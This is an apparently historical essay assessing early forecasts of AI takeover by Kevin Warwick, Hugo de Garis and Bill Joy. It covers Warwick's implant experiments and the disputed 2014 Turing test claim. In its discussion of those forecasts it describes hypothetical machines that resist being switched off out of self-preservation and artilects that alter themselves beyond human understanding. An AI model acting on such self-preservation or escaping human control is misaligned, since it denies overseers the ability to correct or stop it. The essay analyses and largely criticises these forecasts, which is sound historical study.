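Machines would do better than the superhuman only if people gave them control, and Warwick explained how that might happen. He described a defence system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless aircraft, without waiting for a human. If its makers let it make its own decisions, it might fire first, particularly against an enemy with a similar system. Switching it off would leave its own side open to attack. Wiener had warned that the operator of a fast machine may not know when to switch it off, and Warwick added that an operator who does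 know may not dare to do it.

The best part of Warwick's case does not require machines to be more intelligent than people. He later accepted this, telling Archives of IT that a fairly simple fighting machine that learns for itself could come to treat its own side as the enemy, without being superintelligent or part of an enormous network.

A takeover also requires machines that have goals. According to Andrew, Warwick thought the danger came from machines that people had given a goal of self-preservation, or that had evolved one. Computer networks that traded on the stock market were a likely case, because they worked too fast for people to check them. Such a goal would explain why a machine might resist being switched off, but not why machines would keep people on farms, hunt them for sport or stage gladiatorial combats, as Warwick suggested they might. A machine that outdid people at every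 task would also have little use for human labour.

Andrew described the farmyard chapter of the book as a worst-case scenario. In the article, Warwick dropped that qualification and told readers that they "must be ready to face a life of slavery". The argument about dependence supports a warning that people might lose control of some machines, but Warwick made the forecast sensational by depicting humans as livestock and presenting the rise of the machines as certain.

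Andrew thought it was premature of Warwick to expect a deliberate takeover, but he wrote that the message deserved careful attention because machines could hasten disaster in less dramatic ways. Countries might use them in wars. People might play down harmful side effects for short-term benefits, as they had with cars, or rely on systems that then failed because of an unforeseen bug. John Durant, who reviewed the book for the New Statesman, was less persuaded. He thought computers expressed human power rather than threatening it, and he wondered why Warwick continued his research if he believed his own thesis.

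Warwick did suggest a remedy. The publisher's description of his *March of the Machines* (1997) mentions an urgent need for an anti-proliferation treaty. That proposal could have begun a policy discussion, but the description places it after the robots with the brain power of a wasp and the claim that the "Terminator" could become reality.

### The robots at Reading

Warwick had built small mobile robots called the Seven Dwarfs, which avoided obstacles, looked for a recharging station when they needed one and improved with practice. Later versions exchanged simple signals, which let them behave as a group, and their control programs improved over successive generations in imitation of natural evolution. Andrew thought this was worthwhile work. Researchers who build physical robots have to deal with uneven floors and irregular objects, which those who only simulate robots on a computer can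 easily overlook.

However, the robots provided almost no evidence for the forecast. Andrew noted that the book acknowledged an enormous gap between these robots and any machine that might challenge humanity. He also thought Warwick underestimated how much more flexible and powerful biological adaptation is than anything machines had shown. The publisher's marketing for the 2004 edition of Warwick's *March of the Machines* made the gap seem much smaller. It advertised robots that taught each other lessons and behaved "as they wish with regard to human beings", a description that could fit a robot that steers around a person's foot.

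The publisher's copy from 1997 also contained the boldest dates, predicting that robots with the brain power of a cat would come soon and that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years. Another blurb for the book predicted cat-level robots within five years and robots more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty. Nobody had built a robot with a cat's abilities by 2002 or one with a human's by 2007, though the fifty-year limit runs to 2047. Publishers usually write such copy, and in his article Warwick wrote only of "the not too distant future". But many more people read a blurb than a book. Moravec had at least published the calculation behind his comparisons between computers and brains.

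### Two implants

In the late 1990s Warwick turned to connecting machines with his own body. His group had already equipped its building with a system that used smartcards to track people from doorway to doorway. Around 1996 or 1997 the researchers began to discuss putting an identification tag inside a person. They had some identification chips, made for tagging computers, in glass capsules about two and a half centimetres long, but one exploded when they boiled it to sterilise it.

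In 1998, Warwick's family doctor, George Boulos, sterilised a chip in an oven and implanted it in Warwick's left arm. For about ten days, the computer in his building tracked Warwick, opened doors for him, switched on lights and greeted him with "Hello Professor Warwick". He described himself as the first human with an implanted radio-frequency identification device. The chip had no connection to his nerves, and smartcards had already shown that the building could track people without surgery. The experiment showed that a fragile tag could work under the skin, a new but modest result.

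The 2002 implant was much more ambitious. Surgeons placed an array of 100 electrodes in the median nerve of Warwick's left arm, with wires that ran up the arm and out through the skin. The array could pick up signals on their way to the hand and also send pulses back towards the brain. Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2003) reported the results in *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems*, published in the peer-reviewed journal Archives of Neurology. The trial ran from 14 March to 18 June 2002 and had one healthy volunteer, Warwick.

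While Warwick was blindfolded, sensors on an artificial hand sent information about force and slipping to his nerve. He used the implant to make the hand grip an object with an appropriate force. He also did this over the internet from New York, with the hand in Reading. He steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his own hand while a computer decoded the nerve signals. His response to the pulses improved considerably during the trial, which suggested that he was learning to interpret them. He had no infection and no noticeable loss of feeling or movement. The surgeons removed the implant because the connection through his skin was wearing out.

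The paper is good evidence that the implant carried usable signals in both directions. Its only subject was the lead author, so it cannot show how well the method would work for other people or how often it would cause harm. It also does not show that a paralysed person could steer a wheelchair this way, because the subject steered with a healthy hand, and a spinal injury can stop the brain's signals from reaching the arm.

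Warwick (2007) also described wearing a baseball cap with ultrasonic sensors that sent more frequent pulses to his nerve as an object came closer. After about six weeks of learning to recognise the pulses, he could move around the laboratory blindfolded without bumping into things. He reported that in June 2002 Boulos put two electrodes into a nerve of Warwick's wife, Irena, and that Warwick felt a pulse each time she closed her hand. He called this telegraphic communication between two nervous systems, and remembered thinking of Alexander Graham Bell's first telephone call and of a Nobel prize. The comparison with a telegraph is fair, since a pulse for each closed hand is a very simple code, far from the exchange of thoughts he hoped would follow.

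According to Warwick, other researchers later gave the same type of implant to a handful of paralysed people, who used it to control a cursor or a robot hand. *Restoration of motor control and proprioceptive and cutaneous sensation in humans* describes amputees who had related arrays implanted in their arm nerves and could then move a virtual hand and feel sensations from their missing hand.

Warwick connected all this to a robot takeover, although none of it makes one more likely. Scientific American reported his prediction that people without implants would be at a serious disadvantage because they could not communicate with the superintelligent machines at the top of society. Audiences could still separate the two ideas. *Slaves of the machines*, a Times Higher Education review of his book *QI*, described an Edinburgh audience that accepted the case for implants to help disabled people.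 Warwick found it harder to persuade people that computers would soon take over the world.

### The Christmas Lectures of 2000

In 2000 the Royal Institution, a scientific body in London, chose Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures. Michael Faraday had started the series in 1825 to present science to young people, and Channel 4 was to televise Warwick's lectures. *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (Colton, 2000), an opinion article published on 21 December, attacked the choice. Simon Colton, an AI researcher, wrote it on behalf of the committee of a group that described itself as Britain's largest and oldest AI society, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour.

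Colton objected to Warwick's prediction, his publicity and his science. On the prediction, he complained that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's view that robots would soon be able to take over, yet Warwick was often presented to the public as an AI expert. He grouped Warwick with Penrose, who had argued that computers would never be intelligent. In his view, both exploited computer science to tell fortunes, as astrologers exploit astronomy. The society was therefore objecting to confident long-range forecasts in either direction, rather than defending optimism about AI against an alarmist.

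But Colton gave no argument that the prediction was false and no figures for what the majority believed. He wrote that the society refrained from long-term predictions, partly to discourage people such as Warwick, and preferred to work on proving theorems and finding protein structures. This was a respectable scientific policy, but it meant that journalists who wanted to write about the long term had to ask less cautious researchers.

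Colton called Warwick "a masterful self-publicist on fashionable but debatable science". Warwick remembered that a group at the University of Sussex had also complained of his "publicity machine". He told Archives of IT that his sixteen-year-old daughter, who had finished her exams and had nothing to do, handled the publicity for the 1998 implant. She photocopied some notes and posted them to newspapers, and he said the response was far bigger than he expected. The story makes the operation sound small and harmless, but it also confirms that he sought the coverage, though this has no bearing on whether robots will rule.

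Colton's scientific objection was to the 1998 implant. He wrote that Warwick could have achieved the same effect with a badge on his shirt, and that the experiment trivialised important technology such as pacemakers. He was right about the badge, as Warwick's own smartcards had shown. That point does not apply to the electrodes surgeons implanted in 2002, which did something no badge could do, but Colton was writing fifteen months before that operation.

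Warwick's short reply, published in Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000), was that the lectures were "all about exciting kids and people about science". Alan Winter, the Royal Institution's director of operations, called him a respected academic and a good communicator, and said the lectures were not a showcase for his research. The institution had received 28 complaints, and Winter thought a number of them looked remarkably similar. The society's committee had considered complaining to the advertising regulator about the institution describing Warwick as an AI expert, but decided against it. It was also thinking of holding a conference called "robots won't rule".

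In January Rayner, a reader who worked for a company in Swindon, defended Warwick. He had attended all the lectures with his youngest son and found them balanced and thought-provoking. He wrote that academic scientists seemed invariably to criticise any colleague who reached a wide audience. His letter is useful evidence about the lectures, which Colton had criticised before the series was over. But Colton had conceded that Warwick probably would not tell the children they would end up as slaves of robots. He worried that the lectures would lend authority to someone who often said so elsewhere, and balanced lectures could do that as well as alarming ones.

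The lectures did touch on the theme. *RI Christmas Lectures 2000*, a summary by the production company Windfall Films, raises the questions of whether humans are being left behind and who will be best suited to thrive in a technological future. But in *The race to control the robot*, Warwick told teachers that children who got involved with computers and robotics would steer the future and "control what happens to us all". Three years earlier he had told academics that humanity would ultimately lose all control. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though he may have changed his mind or adapted his message to the audience.

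### The Turing test event of 2014

Warwick's next major dispute with AI researchers was over a claim about an existing program. On Saturday 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, he and his colleague Huma Shah held a Turing test competition at the Royal Society in London. In the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), Warwick declared that a program had passed the test for the first time. By then he was a visiting professor at Reading and held a senior post at Coventry University.

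The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Thirty judges each held five rounds of conversation. In each round, a judge had five minutes to exchange typed messages with a human and one of five programs, then decided which was which. Ten judges, or 33 percent, failed to identify Eugene as a machine. The organisers had set the pass mark at more than 30 percent, so the program would have failed if one more judge had been right. According to Coventry University, the 33 percent included judges who were unsure. With so few judges, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 20 and 50 percent.

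The main criticism was that Turing had never set such a pass mark. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), whose author also wrote a book on the test, explained that this was a forecast of computers' progress. To pass the test, a program had to be so convincing that judges did no better than chance, but these judges had been right almost 70 percent of the time. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who had served as a judge, estimated that the time limit allowed only four or five exchanges with each partner.

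The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also questioned the program and published the exchange as *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*. When he asked which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest, it replied that it could not choose at the moment. It said that a camel has between two and four legs, and later gave the same answer, word for word, for an ant. Changing the subject and falling back on stock replies are tricks that go back to ELIZA, a program that Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s.

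Warwick (2014) answered within days in an Independent article, *How the Turing Test was passed…and why it matters*. He argued that Turing had set the five-minute limit and that nothing in Turing's rules required a program to pose as an adult. He also said this was a truer test than earlier ones because the judges had been free to ask anything. An unnamed judge agreed that the questions were unrestricted, but thought the claims might be overblown and said some judges had been confused about the rules. Warwick conceded that two-thirds of the judges had not been fooled and wrote, "We should not overstate the results". The organisers later went further in a question-and-answer piece for Cambridge University Press, accepting that nobody had passed the test "in the sense that Turing would have envisaged".

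Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing at Imperial College London, objected both to the claim and to its effect on the field. He thought it a great shame that the media had reported a pass, because this "reduces the worth of serious AI research", according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Colton had expressed a similar worry in 2000. WNYC's *The Turing Test Is Not What You Think It Is* (2014) reports that Kurzweil also rejected the claim, so distrust of AI itself does not explain the reaction. British AI researchers had not shut Warwick out either, since the competition's independent adjudicator, John Barnden, was a former head of the society whose committee had opposed the Christmas Lectures.

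Shanahan and the book's author based their criticism on Turing's paper and the design of the event, and did not mention Warwick's earlier career. Technology journalists brought it up immediately. In Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test*, Mike Masnick called Warwick's involvement the biggest red flag of all. He cited the 1998 implant, a 2010 story from Warwick's laboratory about the first human "infected with a computer virus", and a defunct website that had catalogued Warwick's media appearances. Neowin's *That claim that a computer 'passed' the Turing Test was crap* also went back to 1998.

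Masnick's account was sometimes unfair. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Failing Turing Test*, he said it was unclear whether the first implant had ever done anything, although even Colton's complaint about the badge assumed that it worked. He also said that the program's designers had told the judges they were talking to a 13-year-old, which Warwick denied. More broadly, he argued that reporters should have checked who had set up the trial and how. Few did, and many outlets, including the Guardian, the Washington Post and NBC News, reported a pass, evidently undeterred by Warwick's reputation.

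The journalists who distrusted Warwick in 2014 did so because of his cyborg publicity and stories like the one about the computer virus. Neither Techdirt nor Neowin held *March of the Machines* against him.

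## Hugo de Garis and the artilect war

De Garis also expected machines to surpass humanity, but he predicted that billions would die in a war between people over whether to build such machines. He called a superintelligent machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect", and he made the prediction while trying to build the first artificial brain himself.

De Garis, an Australian born in 1947, studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics. He worked with computers in industry before taking a doctorate in AI in Brussels in his forties. He moved to Japan in 1992 and in 1993 joined ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto. In 2000 he returned to Brussels to work at Starlab, a private laboratory. When Starlab went bankrupt in 2001, he moved to Utah State University, and after 2006 he taught at Wuhan and Xiamen universities in China. He retired in 2010.

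He already knew how to get publicity. In a draft of his book *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) recalled campaigning in the 1980s as a "masculist" who wanted to free men from supporting wives without careers. He appeared in the media more than 150 times in half a dozen countries, and he wrote that this had taught him he could push a new ideology to journalists.

### Evolving a brain in hardware

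An artificial neural network is a set of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass signals to one another through connections of different strengths. For his doctorate, de Garis used networks of 16 units. Each unit was connected to every unit, including itself, which made 256 connections. He wrote each connection's strength as eight binary digits, so a string of 2,048 digits described a whole network.

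He started with, for example, 100 random strings, each describing a network that moved a pair of stick legs on a screen. The program discarded the strings whose legs walked the shortest distances. It copied the rest with small random changes, swapped sections between them, and repeated the process for hundreds of generations. Programmers call this imitation of natural selection a genetic algorithm. De Garis later evolved separate networks for walking, turning and detecting signals. He thought that thousands of them together would deserve to be called a brain, but his computer slowed noticeably with a dozen.

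In 1992 an electronic engineer told de Garis about field-programmable gate arrays, chips that rewire their own circuits when they receive a string of binary digits. De Garis realised that a genetic algorithm could evolve that string, so evolution could run in the chip at electronic speed. This approach, called evolvable hardware, became a research field with its own conferences, and he considered himself its father.

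At ATR he used the idea in the CAM-Brain project. The initials stand for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes at every tick of a clock according to its own state and the states of its neighbours. McLennan (1999), in *Building Artificial Brains*, a student paper for a course called "AI: Hope and Hype", explained how the machine was to grow a network inside a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells:

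1. The machine scatters neurons through the cube at random. They send out growth signals, which extend branches through the neighbouring cells, and connections form where branches meet.
2. The machine feeds a stream of ones and zeros into the network and compares what comes out with what the designers want.
3. A computer attached to the machine selects the best networks. The machine mixes and mutates the strings that produced them, and the cycle begins again.

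A full run would test 30 to 100 networks in each of 200 to 600 generations and take about a second. An earlier machine from MIT needed up to 69 minutes. Each finished network, or module, would have about 1,000 neurons, and people would connect tens of thousands of modules into a brain. The brain would use radio to control Robokoneko (Japanese for "robot kitten"). According to McLennan, the group freely admitted that it had chosen a kitten to attract the media.

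McLennan admired the hardware but noticed an inconsistency in the plan. De Garis evolved each module of 1,000 neurons because he held that even one was too complex for people to design, yet he expected people to design the connections among 32,000 modules.

Movement was also difficult, because a good module took about 60,000 trials to evolve. That was far too many to run on a real robot, and even a simulation of the full kitten was too slow. The group therefore used a simpler simulated kitten made of blocks and set approximate starting values by hand. By March 1999 this model could walk, veer left, bow and stretch. Nobody had built the physical robot to test whether these movements would work on a real floor.

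### What the project delivered

*CAM-Brain*, de Garis's 1996 progress report, described a project to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Most researchers then used networks of tens or hundreds of neurons, and he recalled that people laughed at him. The Krasnow Institute, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, announced that his group expected to finish the project's machine, a robot kitten and the design of a brain with 10,000 modules by the end of 1997. When de Garis visited a national laboratory in California in January 1999, Bashor (1999) reported in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* that the kitten should be running about within a couple of years. By the time of the visit, the planned brain had shrunk to 40 million neurons. De Garis said he would consider the project a success if the kitten could amuse an average person for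 half an hour.

The first machine reached Kyoto in early 1999 with bugs. The manufacturer had stopped selling the chips, so Michael Korkin, the engineer who built the machine in Colorado, had to buy untested ones and test them himself. Proper experiments could not begin until mid-2000, so the speeds McLennan gave were the designers' expectations for a machine that did not yet work reliably.

*Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis, De Penning and colleagues, 2001) presented some of the first results from the real hardware, for modules of about 1,000 neurons each. In his draft of the same year, de Garis gave the example of a module that could tell whether a line was moving up or down. Some modules failed to evolve, and he had no theory of how to improve them. He admitted that he had no artificial brain to show, but argued in his defence that the machine could handle 75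 million neurons, which was "only one order of magnitude off" his target. The machine had room for that many neurons, but nobody had evolved the tens of thousands of useful modules needed to fill it, let alone connected them.

In August 2002 the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick passed on de Garis's own account that the project had "died" (Broderick 2002, *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*).

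De Garis tried again in China, with a larger team and a ready-made robot. *The China-Brain Project*, a report by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues on the first six months, promised a brain of 10,000 to 50,000 modules by the end of 2011, on a budget of 10.5 million yuan. The brain would control hundreds of behaviours in a two-legged robot, and one group was to give the robot some degree of self-awareness. So far the team had evolved modules that recognised faces, shoes and mobile phones. For the faces, it had used five photographs of each of six people. A shoe detector rejected a face about 95 percent of the time. The team had decided to control the robot's movements with the manufacturer's software instead of evolving them, although de Garis had started out by evolving movement. He retired a year before the project was due to end.

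A failure to build a brain in 2001 is weak evidence about whether anyone can build one by 2100, and de Garis wrote that others would succeed even if he did not. But he hoped that his standing as a professional brain builder would help him raise the alarm, and each missed deadline made that harder. He seems to have known how he came across, because after listing his academic honours for the reader, he wrote that he was at least "a competent crank".

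### A trillion trillion times the human brain

De Garis argued his artilect war thesis for more than twenty years. He published the first version, *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), in AI Magazine, the journal of the field's main American society. In it he called for a world conference on which species would dominate the planet. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), an essay for a philosophy journal, was more carefully reasoned than the later versions. He argued that an artilect would improve itself by experimenting on its own design, and that those experiments might alter whatever had made it sympathetic to people. Since people could not understand the changes, they could never be sure of its attitude, and he concluded that hostilities could not be ruled out.

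The book came out in 2005. For a 2008 conference on general-purpose AI he condensed it into a paper with the same title. In de Garis's paper *The Artilect War*, the estimate of what physics permits runs as follows:

- The brain has 100 billion (10^11) neurons. Each has about 10,000 (10^4) connections, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second. Multiplying these gives 10^16 bits a second.
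- A hand-held object contains about 10^24 atoms. If each atom stores one bit and can switch in a quadrillionth of a second, the object can process 10^39 bits a second. De Garis gave the figure as roughly 10^40.
- Dividing 10^40 by 10^16 gives 10^24, or a trillion trillion.

An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10^52 bits a second, a trillion trillion trillion times the brain's rate. De Garis compared only raw signalling rates, whereas Moravec had scaled up from programs that did the work of the retina.

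He expected the memory to exist by about 2020 because the components on chips had been shrinking steadily, and he thought they would reach the size of an atom by then. They did not shrink that far, and the largest solid-state drives on sale in 2020 held 100 terabytes, slightly under 10^15 bits, or about a billionth of his forecast.

Heat is a more basic obstacle. At room temperature, a computer that erases one bit must release at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. A device that erased 10^40 bits a second would give off at least 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the earth. De Garis knew that ordinary circuits this dense would explode. He relied on reversible computing, which avoids the heat by never erasing information, but reversible chips are still experimental.

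Even if the hardware is possible, the number measures switching, not intelligence. De Garis recognised this too, and he expected neuroscientists to use molecule-sized robots to discover what else intelligence required. His best reason for expecting them to succeed was that nature already assembles intelligent brains out of ordinary molecules. That is a good argument that a machine as intelligent as a person is possible, but it doesn't support the claim that a machine could be a trillion trillion times more intelligent, or even that such a multiple means anything.

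The paper's introduction nevertheless announces a proof that artilects "will have" these capacities, while the calculation ends by showing only that an artilect could be godlike if someone can make it intelligent. The predicted war does not depend on the number, since a machine only several times more capable than people would raise the same question of whether to build it.

### Why the Terrans would strike first

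De Garis expected the dispute to start when people noticed their household robots becoming more intelligent every year and asked how far this would go. Their answers would divide humanity. "Cosmists" would want to build artilects, as a kind of religion and as the next step in evolution. "Terrans" would want to stop them, because an artilect might come to regard people as pests. A third group, the "Cyborgs", would hope to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, but Terrans would find them just as alien as the machines.

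Terrans would not accept assurances that artilects were safe. Engineers would have to evolve such complex machines, as de Garis evolved his modules, and so could not predict their behaviour. The only way to reduce the risk to zero would be never to build them. But the industry would be too large to stop easily, and neither the United States nor China could risk letting the other get ahead in robot soldiers.

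The Terrans would have to kill the Cosmists before artilects existed, because artilects could easily defeat any human army. They would think it reasonable to sacrifice a few million people to save billions. The Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves, and each side's preparations would give the other a stronger reason to strike early.

Strategists have long worried about the pressure to strike first, which can cause wars but does not make them inevitable. De Garis repeatedly compared the dispute over artilects with the one between capitalism and communism. In the cold war, two heavily armed blocs feared a first strike for four decades, and neither launched one. His only reason for expecting the artilect dispute to end differently was that the stakes would be higher, but higher stakes might also make both sides more cautious.

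His confidence varied even within a single text. In the abstract of the 2008 paper, he states that the war will kill billions, but he later writes that it "may" happen, and then that it is "likely". In the opening chapter of the 2001 draft, he calls a major war almost certain, but in the chapter that describes the war, he calls his ideas tentative and, from the point where the Cosmists go into hiding, mere speculation.

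The events leading to war also changed. In the 2001 draft, machines cause some disaster, perhaps by poisoning their owners, and eventually almost every country bans further development. Several hundred Cosmists then hide on an asteroid, disguised as miners or a religious order, and develop a weapon that can devastate the earth. The 2008 version has no asteroid, and the Terrans instead seize control of a world government and begin a purge.

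De Garis wrote that such details did not matter much, because many scenarios would end in billions of deaths. In doing so, he treated a possible war as a nearly inevitable one. To show that war was likely, he needed to explain why peaceful outcomes were not, including a ban that held or a negotiated limit on machines' capabilities. He did argue that a ban would be hard to enforce if people could build artilects in a basement. Yet in his own story the ban drives the Cosmists off the planet. In the 1990 essay he had proposed sending them to a distant world as a possible solution, though he worried that their artilects might come back.

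The forecast also requires machines to improve slowly. In an intelligence explosion lasting seconds, nobody would have time to form parties and raise armies, and de Garis accepted that the debate would then be irrelevant. He thought a sudden leap unlikely for fifty years or so, because neuroscientists would work out the brain one piece at a time. Those decades would allow time for diplomacy as well as war.

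### The death toll

De Garis called the result "gigadeath" and estimated the death toll from a graph of deaths in major wars. The graph has three historical points: 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He extended the curve to the late twenty-first century and read off "billions".

The arithmetic roughly works. If deaths grew by a constant percentage each year between 1815 and 1945, and continued to do so, a war in 2090 would kill between 4 billion and 17 billion people. The upper figure exceeds any likely population of the earth, which shows how unreliable it is to extrapolate from three points. The trend also depends on which wars are included. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, as many as de Garis gave for the First World War, and including it would make the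 rise much less regular. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

At best, such a graph shows how deadly a great war might be. It cannot show that one will happen, or that people would fight it over AI. De Garis also gave inconsistent totals for political deaths in the twentieth century, about 200 million in the essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* and about 300 million in the 2008 paper. A better argument, which needed no graph, was that nuclear arsenals could already kill on an enormous scale.

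### A warning from a Cosmist

Unlike most people who raise an alarm, de Garis wanted the technology he warned about to be built. In the 2001 draft he said he was a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private. His ultimate goal was for at least part of humanity to build artilects, and he thought it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if people never did.

De Garis defended building artilects with a story about an alien who visits the earth 3 billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. The bacteria are safer, but there will never be an Einstein or a Beethoven. De Garis thought people who refused to build artilects would be making the same mistake. The story relies on the reader valuing Beethoven more than bacteria. A reader who thinks people matter because, unlike bacteria, they have lives they want to continue can accept everything in the story and still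 be a Terran, someone who opposes building artilects.

De Garis was plainly torn about his work. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he wrote that he was horrified at the thought that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath". He wanted the public to be able to stop the Cosmists if it chose. But he kept building artificial brains, arguing that dangerous machines were decades away and useful ones would come first.

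De Garis often asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes, but the votes usually split almost evenly. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. However, his audiences had chosen to attend a talk on artilects and had just heard him describe them. In his own scenario, most people side with the Terrans once they are frightened.

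### Who listened

Journalists took an early interest in de Garis. Wired interviewed him in 1997, and Hal Finney, a programmer who discussed the interview on a mailing list, thought the future de Garis described was somewhat similar to Moravec's. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) took de Garis to mean that the Cosmists would escape into space from an earth dominated by Terrans. In 2000, the Discovery Channel broadcast de Garis's fears for his grandchildren. The BBC later matched him against Kurzweil, with Kurzweil as the optimist.

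He also appeared in documentaries. *Building Gods* presented his beliefs alongside Warwick's, and *Transcendent Man*, a 2009 film about Kurzweil, interviewed him. He described the war again in *Singularity or Bust*. IEET's *The Artilect War* (2014) reposted an extract from it for readers interested in the ethics of new technology. A 2009 Forbes article brought his views to business readers. In a blog's copy of that article, *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), he admits that he was privately a Cosmist but publicly had "mixed feelings". The interviewer in Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* thought he was probably best known for the artilect war, although he had spent two decades working on artificial brains.

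Academics were harder to interest. De Garis spent about a year trying to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects. Singer replied that he could not decide where to place de Garis between a "total flake" and a "genius ahead of his time". A literary agent found an early manuscript well written but "fantastical". De Garis said that many of his colleagues did not take the ideas seriously.

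Published replies by computer scientists are scarce. McLennan assessed the engineering in detail but did not discuss the war. A student project at Stanford University (2004) contrasted de Garis's "dismal" outlook with the views of two prominent AI researchers, Stuart Russell and James Hendler, who expected humanoid robots to become fairly common in homes, but it did not quote either of them responding to him. The small community working on general-purpose AI was more welcoming and invited him to its conferences. Before the 2009 meeting, a blogger who could not attend singled out his talk in *the china brain project and the future of industry* (2009), but for the artificial brain, not the war. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who worked with him in China, shared his hopes for artilects but expected their arrival to be peaceful. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, read the book more closely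 and treated it as a religious vision of the apocalypse.

No AI society seems to have campaigned against de Garis as the British one did against Warwick. He worked in Japan, Belgium, Utah and China, and nobody asked him to give televised lectures to children, so his colleagues had less reason to protest. They may also have thought him too eccentric to answer. Either way, their silence suggests that few computer scientists formed their opinion of AI risk by studying his argument. If he affected the subject's reputation, it was probably through the way journalists and film-makers portrayed it.

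In the 2001 draft, de Garis expected intellectuals to lose interest if the machines were slow to arrive, while journalists kept the subject in public view with dire predictions like his own. He wrote that people could be warned only so many times before they became jaded.

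## Bill Joy's essay and computer scientists' replies, 2000 to 2008

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) warned Wired readers that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could drive humanity extinct. He proposed that people give up some of the research. Joy received replies within weeks, whereas de Garis spent years trying to get academics to answer him.

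Joy's colleagues could not easily dismiss him as an outsider or a showman. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, helped design three families of microprocessors, and co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist. Karin, who directed an American supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy had also co-chaired the president's advisory committee on information technology (Karin, 2000). Joy took his forecasts of intelligent machines from Moravec and Kurzweil, who had mostly welcomed the prospect.

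### From Kurzweil's book to a warning

Joy dated his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil told the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of conscious robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

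One passage in it troubled Joy most. It described people handing over more and more decisions to machines because the machines made better ones, until society became too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Warwick had made much the same argument about dependence. The reader learns only on the next page that the passage's author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. One of his bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in his reasoning, and thought that calling him a Luddite did not answer it. Joy was right about that, but quoting a terrorist at length gave hostile readers an easy way to avoid the argument.

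Moravec's book *Robot* supplied a second scenario. When North and South America joined, northern mammals displaced nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec wrote that robot industries in a completely free market would similarly bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought the taxes he had described to Platt could delay this, perhaps for a long time.

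Joy's own contribution was to explain why he thought these technologies more dangerous than nuclear weapons:

- They can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one engineered virus or tiny robot can become many.
- They do not require rare materials or large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".
- Companies were developing them for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in secret laboratories that they could control.

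Joy had expected the improvement of computer chips to slow around 2010, but recent work on electronics built from single molecules persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years. Personal computers would then be a million times more powerful by 2030, after twenty doublings, one every 18 months. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible, and that from there it was "only a small step to a robot species".

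Joy's argument about self-replication is strongest for engineered diseases, because nature already contains organisms that multiply and kill. It is weaker for nanotechnology. Joy feared "gray goo", a mass of tiny machines that reproduce until they have destroyed all life, and he thought the breakthrough needed to build them was quite likely within twenty years. Nobody had built such a machine by 2020, and nobody has since. He also gave no reason why the step from one intelligent robot to a self-reproducing species should be small. To copy itself, a robot would need mines, factories and power stations, or people willing to supply it.

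Some of Joy's language was sensational. He wrote that humanity was on the verge of "the further perfection of extreme evil" and was entering the century with no plan, no control and no brakes. He also repeated the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 percent, without examining how Leslie had reached it. But he admitted that he was a generalist still looking for answers, and unlike Moravec or de Garis, he wanted to prevent the future he described.

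### Giving up some of the research

Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. Humanity could spread into space, but most people would be left behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Engineers could also build defences, such as the shield of protective nanomachines that Drexler had proposed. Joy thought that such a shield might attack the living world it was meant to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. That left what he called relinquishment, limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

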